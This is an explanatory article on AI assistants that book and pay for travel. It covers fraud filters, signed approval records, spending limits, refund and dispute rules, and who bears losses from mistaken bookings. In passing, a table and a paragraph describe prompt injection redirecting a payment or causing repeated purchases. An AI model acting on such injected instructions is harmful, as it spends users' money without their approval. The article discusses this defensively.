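After the user approves, a payment can still fail because it looks like fraud. Sellers use filters to stop thieves who test stolen card numbers with software, and an assistant's purchase can look much like one of these tests.

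Pogorelec (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that sellers will have to do most of the adjusting. Their existing checkouts can accept the tokens, but the fraud systems in front of those checkouts may still reject them. In its guide for businesses, OpenAI asks sellers to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from software, and to work with their payment and fraud-prevention companies. OpenAI is also working with the fraud-prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with payment providers including Adyen and Stripe.

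Better identification should reduce accidental rejections, but a seller that refuses assistants on principle will still turn away one with a valid payment token. United announced its ban two days before the wallet launched. Amazon had moved to block Meta's Muse almost immediately, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

If a hotel declines the payment at checkout, the traveler can choose another room, but if its fraud system cancels the booking hours later, the traveler may already have bought flights they can't return. Before paying for another part of the trip, the assistant should therefore wait for the first seller to confirm the booking, not just for the bank to approve the charge. The seller may still cancel after that, so the assistant should keep checking the booking.

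The assistant also shouldn't retry immediately after a payment is declined. A slow page can show an error after the seller has accepted the payment, so the assistant should first check for a confirmation email or a new booking in the user's account. An assistant without a retry limit can repeat the same attempt dozens of times, as GPT-4o mini did in an airline test. The assistant needs new approval to use a different card or seller, because the travelers agreed to a different purchase.

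### Signed records of what the user approved

A bank that receives a charge for €790 can't tell whether the travelers approved this room, another room or nothing. The assistant's company may have a record, but the bank would have to trust that nobody changed it. A digital signature, like the ones some assistants use to identify themselves to websites, solves this problem. The user's device signs the purchase details, and if someone later changes €790 to €970, the signature no longer matches.

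These signed records are called mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025. A cart mandate covers specific items at a specific price, and the user signs it at the time of purchase. An intent mandate covers instructions the user gives in advance so the assistant can make a purchase while the user is away.

For the example trip, a cart mandate could cover one double room from May 6 to May 11 for €790, leaving the assistant nothing to decide. An intent mandate could instead let the assistant choose any refundable room for two in the center on those dates for up to $1,000. A valid signature on an intent mandate therefore proves only that the purchase was within the limits, not that the travelers would have chosen that room.

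Mastercard's system, Verifiable Intent, links the user's approval to the transaction so that the payment can go ahead only if the two match. On November 12, 2026, Mastercard and three other companies announced that an assistant had used it to buy a real airline ticket, as FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports. The purchase went as follows:

1. An assistant from Booked AI retrieved live offers from a major airline through Travelport, a company that distributes airline fares.
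2. The user looked at the flight and fare in a chat, then approved the exact booking and amount.
3. Verifiable Intent attached this approval to the transaction.
4. Mastercard's Agent Pay made the payment with a token. Basis Theory, a company that stores payment data, kept the real card details, so the assistant never saw the number.
5. Travelport and the airline's own systems completed the booking and issued the ticket.

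The payment would have stopped if the transaction had differed from the approved purchase, and any later purchase would have required a new approval. The airline remained the seller throughout, with no intermediate checkout. Travelport's chief technology officer, Andrew Jordan, argued that airlines therefore don't have to give up control of sales or payment to work with assistants. This arrangement addresses part of the concern behind bans such as United's, though Travelport would still be an intermediary.

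The purchase was a demonstration, and the companies didn't disclose the airline, flight, price or a date for commercial use. One successful purchase also can't show how reliably the system would stop one that should fail. A stronger test would change the date, amount or seller after approval in hundreds of transactions and count how many payments still went through.

Another Mastercard project is closer to a public launch. Mastercard, the Chinese booking platform Trip.com and the payment company Network International have demonstrated purchases through Trip.com's assistant, TripGenie. They expect a commercial launch in early 2027, according to *Mastercard and Trip.com add agentic commerce in travel* (Gibson, 2026). The companies mention selected services such as attractions and add-ons, which are simpler to buy than a whole trip and usually put less money at risk.

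### Which errors matching catches

Matching a payment to an approval protects the user against changes made after the approval. The table applies only if the signed record contains the seller, amount, dates and room or flight, and the system compares each with the order.

| What goes wrong | Does matching stop it? |
|---|---|
| The hotel raises the price after the user approves | Yes |
| A prompt injection redirects the payment to another seller | Yes |
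| The assistant submits the same order twice | Yes, if the approval allows only one purchase |
| The assistant switches to a room with different cancellation terms | Only if the record includes the terms |
| The screen showed the wrong date, and the user approved it | No |
| The hotel's claim of free cancellation is false | No |
| The assistant chose a worse hotel because of its position or a commission | No |
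| The airline charges the right amount but issues the wrong ticket | No, unless someone compares the ticket with the record |

If the record contains only the airline and the amount, the assistant could book the Thursday flight instead of the Wednesday one at the same price, and the payment would still match. Including dates and flight numbers would prevent this mistake. But a very strict match can also reject a correct purchase, for example when the seller writes the hotel's name differently or the exchange rate moves by a cent.

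Matching does not prevent the user from approving a bad choice. If the assistant recommends a flight for $1,380 and misses a $1,330 alternative, the travelers may approve the more expensive one. The signature, token and charge will all be correct. They will also be evidence that the travelers agreed, which could make it harder to argue later that the assistant was at fault. To protect against such choices, the assistant has to compare the options properly and show the runner-up before the travelers approve.

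After payment, the assistant should compare the seller's confirmation with the approved record line by line. This check is easy to automate and catches a wrong ticket while the travelers still have time to act.

### Spending limits and standing permissions

ChatGPT Wallet requires users to approve every purchase, but OpenAI expects them eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods". OpenAI would add stronger safeguards, including identity checks and clear records of authorization.

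This plan goes back at least to the June partnership with Visa, which was meant to include spending caps, restrictions on sellers and thresholds above which the assistant must ask the user. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported at the time that the two companies didn't yet know exactly what users would see. One possible use was for coding assistants to buy computing services within limits the user sets. According to Fortune (2026), Visa expects people to approve most purchases one by one at first, by responding to a notification, and to take time to trust assistants fully.

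#### The case for

Standing permission lets the assistant skip approval requests that aren't worth the user's time. With the values used earlier, asking isn't worthwhile when the possible loss is below about $24. A $20 limit per purchase would let the assistant buy a bus ticket or reserve a museum slot without asking, and the user could save their attention for the hotel.

Comparing the loss that asking prevents with the cost of waiting also helps when an offer may disappear before the user answers. Suppose the assistant finds flights for the example trip at $1,275 instead of $1,380, saving $105, while the travelers are asleep. If the tickets are nonrefundable, asking prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.7 × $1,275, or about $26.78. If there is a 25% chance that the fare will be gone by morning, waiting costs an average of $26.25, plus $0.50 for the interruption, which is almost the same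 amount. The assistant should therefore buy without asking if the chance of losing the fare is clearly higher than 25%, and ask if it is lower.

A spending limit enforced outside the model can also be more dependable than the user's attention. If the card network rejects every charge above $1,275, the limit works as well on the hundredth purchase as on the first.

#### The case against

A spending limit doesn't control what the assistant gets for the money. The travelers had $1,020 left to spend on a hotel, and all three quotes for the double room were below that. A limit set at that amount would have let the assistant book the $966.85 room without the travelers seeing that a refundable one cost less.

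A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. With a $50 cap, an assistant that repeats an order ten times can spend $500. An attacker could use prompt injection to cause the same repeated purchases, and no approval step would interrupt them. Any standing permission therefore also needs a limit on total spending and a maximum number of purchases.

Permission to buy something as broad as "travel" could also cover insurance, seat upgrades and a nonrefundable hotel in the wrong city. Sellers may benefit if they learn the assistant's spending limit. A hotel that knows the assistant can pay up to $1,000 has less reason to offer the room for $900.

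Approval steps may lead some users to abandon a purchase, so a company that earns a commission on each purchase, as Meta plans to do with Muse, could gain by removing those steps. Users should be able to set a low spending limit without the assistant repeatedly suggesting a higher one.

#### A narrow permission

The arguments support standing permission for small purchases and for specific offers that may not last. They don't support giving an assistant $2,400 and asking it to arrange a trip unsupervised. For the flights, the travelers could write:

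> Until Friday at 6 pm, you may buy one round trip for the two of us, leaving on Thursday, May 6, and returning on Tuesday, May 11. The total with two checked bags must not exceed $1,275, and the outbound flight must land before 6 pm local time. Don't add insurance, seats or other extras. Buy only once. If the payment fails or anything is unclear, stop and ask us. Send us the confirmation as soon as you have it.

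The wallet or card network can enforce the amount, the deadline and the limit of one purchase. Checking the arrival time and bags requires details from the airline, so a separate program should check them at checkout before it releases the payment token. The travelers should grant this permission only after confirming that enough suitable hotels fit within the remaining $1,125. Otherwise, a cheap flight could commit them to a trip they can't afford.

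## When the booking is wrong

The user or a program can catch a mistake as soon as the seller's confirmation arrives by comparing it with the approved terms. Correcting the mistake that day may cost nothing, but a traveler who discovers it at the hotel's front desk may lose the whole price.

If something doesn't match, the user should:

1. Pause the assistant, so that it doesn't pay a change fee or book a second room while trying to fix the first.
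2. Save the confirmation and the record of what the user approved.
3. Find out when free cancellation ends, and in which time zone.
4. Check that the right flight or room is still available before canceling the wrong one.
5. Write to the seller before the deadline and ask for a correction or a refund.

For a hotel booked in the wrong month, the message could be short:

> Your confirmation shows five nights from June 5. We meant to book five nights from May 6, and your website shows the same room free on those dates. Please move the booking or cancel it without charge. We noticed the mistake within an hour.

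The hotel may not have to agree, but it loses little by agreeing while it still has months to sell the room again.

### How long the user has to cancel

For flights, a US rule often gives travelers a day to undo a mistake. Under the rule, which appears in eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, an airline must either hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013) applies it to both US and foreign airlines. The rule has three important limits:

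- The customer must book at least a week before departure.
- The airline chooses which of the two options to offer. If it offers only the free hold, someone who has already paid may have no right to cancel.
- The rule covers only bookings made directly with the airline, according to SmarterTravel, a travel advice site. Booking platforms apply their own refund policies, which are usually less generous.

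Comet sends flight bookings through Expedia by default, so a traveler who wants this protection should tell it to book on the airline's site.

The rule doesn't cover hotels, where the right to cancel depends mostly on the rate and local law. If the room is nonrefundable, buying the flights first is safer, because the travelers can still cancel them if the hotel booking fails within the 24 hours.

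The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates, and most of the directive doesn't apply to passenger transport. Hotel rooms are excepted because a hotel sets a room aside for each booking and may not find another guest if the first one withdraws.

### The assistant enters the wrong date

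Suppose the travelers approve the nonrefundable room from May 6 to May 11 for €790, or about $935.76 with the card fee. The hotel's form puts the day before the month, so when the assistant types "05/06", it books five nights from June 5 at the same price. The payment goes through unless the payment system compares the dates as well as the price.

If the hotel refuses to help, the travelers will probably bear most of this loss. The hotel did nothing wrong by accepting an ordinary booking, and US law generally treats contracts made by software as binding. The main law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 of Michigan's version, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The Future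 of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI assistants could qualify as electronic agents and can probably make binding purchases.

The travelers could argue that the hotel should have noticed the mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that books a hotel in France but leaves a note about a conference in Paris, Texas. Similarly, if the assistant had written to the hotel that the guests would arrive on May 6, a court might ask why the hotel accepted a booking for June. But a form with only the booking dates would not alert the hotel to the mistake.

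They could also rely on section 10, which deals with errors. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as an online shop, can undo the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report the mistake promptly and return anything received, without having benefited from it. Companies can't remove this right in their contract terms.

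Stanford Law School and the Future of Privacy Forum apply section 10 to assistants, and warn that users may be able to reverse purchases they had no chance to review. But the wording fits this case poorly, because it covers an individual's error and here the travelers' assistant made the error on the hotel's website. Even if a court treated the error as the travelers' own, the hotel could point to the review page it displayed before payment. A hotel abroad may also argue that its own country's law applies.

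#### Claims against the assistant's company

The travelers have a stronger case on the facts against the company that runs the assistant, because the assistant ordered something they hadn't approved. The saved approval for May 6 and the submitted order for June 5 would prove it. But the company's terms may limit what the travelers can recover.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect in January, months before ChatGPT Wallet launched. Under these terms, OpenAI provides the service "as is", users rely on its output at their "sole risk", and OpenAI's liability is capped at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

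| Subscription | Cap on OpenAI's liability | Part of the $935.76 the travelers would still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $835.76 |
| $20 a month for a year | $240 | $695.76 |
| $200 a month for a year | $2,400 | $0 |

These figures apply only if the claim succeeds, which is far from certain. The terms also exclude indirect losses, which might include the cost of changing a flight to fit the wrong hotel dates.

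The limits apply only as far as the law allows, and users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a US court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on users. OpenAI's terms require arbitration for most disputes but allow users to go to small claims court, which is a more realistic option for a loss of this size.

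### The seller's page shows a false price

Suppose instead that the assistant books the right dates and the hotel's final checkout page shows €790, but the hotel charges €870. The hotel should bear the extra €80, which comes to $94.76 with the card fee.

The travelers should first ask the hotel for a refund, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advises in *How can I get a refund on a product or service*. If the hotel refuses, they can dispute the charge with the card issuer. Los Angeles County's consumer guide explains that a credit card customer can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation but must pay the rest of the bill. The issuer must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and investigate it within 90 days or two billing cycles.

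According to the FTC, a customer has to report the error within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. For a trip booked far ahead, that deadline can pass before the trip begins. If the assistant books in December and the statement goes out on January 2, the period ends on March 3, which could be two months before the travelers arrive. Some card companies may allow more time, but travelers can't count on it.

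A saved copy of the final checkout page would probably decide the dispute. If the €790 appeared only in the search results and the checkout showed €870, then the hotel charged the amount in the order and the assistant failed to re-check the price. The travelers would then have a complaint against the assistant's company, although the hotel may also have broken price-display rules.

#### Why a wrong date is harder to dispute

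A card dispute is less likely to help with the June booking, because the hotel charged the agreed amount and is ready to provide the room it sold. The travelers had also allowed the assistant to pay this hotel, and under US credit card rules, a charge is unauthorized only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card.

Debit card rules can be less favorable. If a customer gives someone else the means to pay, that person's payments generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules for people, and how they apply to software is unsettled. The bank may also lack evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an assistant spent but not what the customer authorized.

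The travelers would have a stronger claim if a prompt injection had sent their money to a seller they had never approved.

### The user approves without reading

Now suppose that the approval screen clearly showed June 5, and one of the travelers approved the booking with Face ID without reading the screen. If the hotel won't cancel, the travelers will almost certainly bear the loss. Section 10 is unlikely to help because the screen gave them a chance to correct the error, and the consent record made at payment shows that they agreed. According to NerdWallet's *Ordered by Mistake?*, asking the seller may be the only option when the buyer made the mistake.

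The travelers would have a better case if the screen had been misleading. An American would read "05/06" as May 6 and could approve the June booking even after checking it carefully. To prove this, the travelers would need a copy of the screen as they saw it. A log entry showing only that they pressed "approve" would hurt their case.

In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express describes a planned protection that would cover the full charge and other reasonable direct costs if an assistant's purchase differs from what the customer authorized. The assistant must be registered with American Express and send it a record of the customer's intent, and the customer must first try to return the purchase. American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" hotel. A request with dates and a maximum price would be easier to enforce.

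The outcome could depend on which document counts as the customer's intent. If it's the original brief for May 6, the June booking is an error that American Express would cover, but if it's the approval screen showing June 5, the booking matches what the customer intended.

American Express hadn't announced a start date for the plan. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that when the wallet became available to Plus subscribers with American Express cards in December 2026, their purchases carried each card's existing protections.

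### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a mistake by travel AI concerns the seller's own chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page on the site stating that Air Canada didn't give the reduction after travel. The airline refused his claim.

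Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and provided a screenshot of the conversation. According to the tribunal, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was right and another wrong. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

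The ruling doesn't make an airline responsible for a traveler's own assistant. If Moffatt had used an assistant that misread a correct page, Air Canada would not have given him false information. The reasoning could help the travelers if the hotel's chatbot told their assistant that a nonrefundable room was refundable. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada.

### What regulators and courts have decided

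The UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

Most of the guidance concerns agents that sellers use with their own customers, but one example, a comparison service that uses AI to recommend the cheapest deals, is closer to a travel assistant. The service must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. A British traveler could therefore point to specific guidance if an assistant hid a commission, but would have to rely on more general principles if it typed the wrong date.

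*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper the CMA published on the same day, describes an imaginary assistant that shops and switches providers for a customer. The suggested safeguards include confirmation of high-risk actions, audit logs and clear liability if the assistant acts outside the customer's instructions. The paper doesn't specify who should reimburse the customer.

In the EU, the Package Travel Directive of 2015 makes a business that agrees to arrange a travel package liable for errors during booking, unless the traveler or extraordinary circumstances caused them. It's unclear when an assistant that books a flight and a hotel together would fall under this rule.

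US regulators and lawmakers have identified the problem but haven't settled it. New York's acting financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, pointed to gaps in liability and card disputes in a June 2026 speech. In *New York's Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie says it expects her department to look first to banks, lenders and other companies it licenses, since it doesn't supervise ordinary sellers.

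Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. The bill would require assistants to follow users' instructions and keep auditable records, and users couldn't waive these duties. But it wouldn't determine who pays when an assistant makes an unauthorized purchase, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill was still in committee when the firm wrote its analysis.

No court appears to have ruled on who pays when a consumer's assistant buys the wrong thing. Amazon v. Perplexity concerned access to a website, and the $31 eggs that Operator bought for a journalist don't appear to have led to a lawsuit. A legal commentary on Mondaq predicts that mistaken purchases, unexpected renewals and wrong products will cause the first major conflicts.

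### Who should pay

Each way of allocating the loss gives someone a reason to prevent mistakes, but each also has a cost.

| Who pays | What this encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| User | Careful reading and tight spending limits | The company that can fix the assistant has less reason to do so |
| Assistant's company | Better testing and clearer approval screens | Users may stop reading, and the company may raise its prices |
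| Seller | Clear checkout pages and easy corrections | Sellers pay for software they don't control and may block it |
| Card issuer or network | Strict standards for assistants and their records | All cardholders share the cost |

OpenAI's terms put most of the loss on the user. At the November panel that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued instead that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) expected sellers to bear the risk of fraud for now, as they do in most online card sales. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that users with a bad booking will try returns and card disputes regardless of the terms, which pushes costs onto sellers and card issuers.

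The earlier approval example shows why a cap on liability matters. Even with an attentive user, 0.9% of bookings went wrong, for an average loss of $8.42 per booking, including those that went right. If the assistant's company had to reimburse the full loss, it would save money by adding a check that cost $3 per booking and caught every remaining mistake. With liability capped at $100 per booking, the company would owe an average of only $0.90, so it would lose money by adding the check.

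Full reimbursement could also make users careless. If they stopped reading because they expected a refund, the average loss would rise to $28.07.

The fairest rule is probably that whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake should pay for it. The assistant's company would pay if the booking differed from what the user approved, or if the approval screen was misleading. The seller would pay for false information on its page, and the user would pay for an error that the approval screen showed clearly. The card issuer could refund the user first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so that the user doesn't have to pursue a large company over one hotel room.

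A bad choice, such as a worse hotel picked because of its position on the page, is harder to deal with than a wrong date because the travelers might have no measurable loss. Audits of many bookings are a better remedy for this than individual claims.

### Records the assistant should keep

The seller, the assistant's company and the payment company may each have accurate records that still don't connect the charge to the task the user set, a gap that Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes. A useful file would therefore link these items with one reference number:

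- the user's request and every later change to it
- the limits and permissions in force at the time
- the seller's final checkout page, with the time, total price and cancellation terms
- the approval screen exactly as the user saw it, and the time of approval
- the order that the assistant submitted, including every date and option
- the payment record and the seller's confirmation
- later messages, changes, cancellations and refunds

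For the June booking, this file would show whether the wrong date first appeared in the request, on the approval screen or in the order.

The file doesn't need full card or passport numbers, which would make it more valuable to a thief. The user should be able to download a copy and keep it until the trip is over and any dispute is closed. The company that runs the assistant shouldn't hold the only copy, since the user may need it for a claim against that company.
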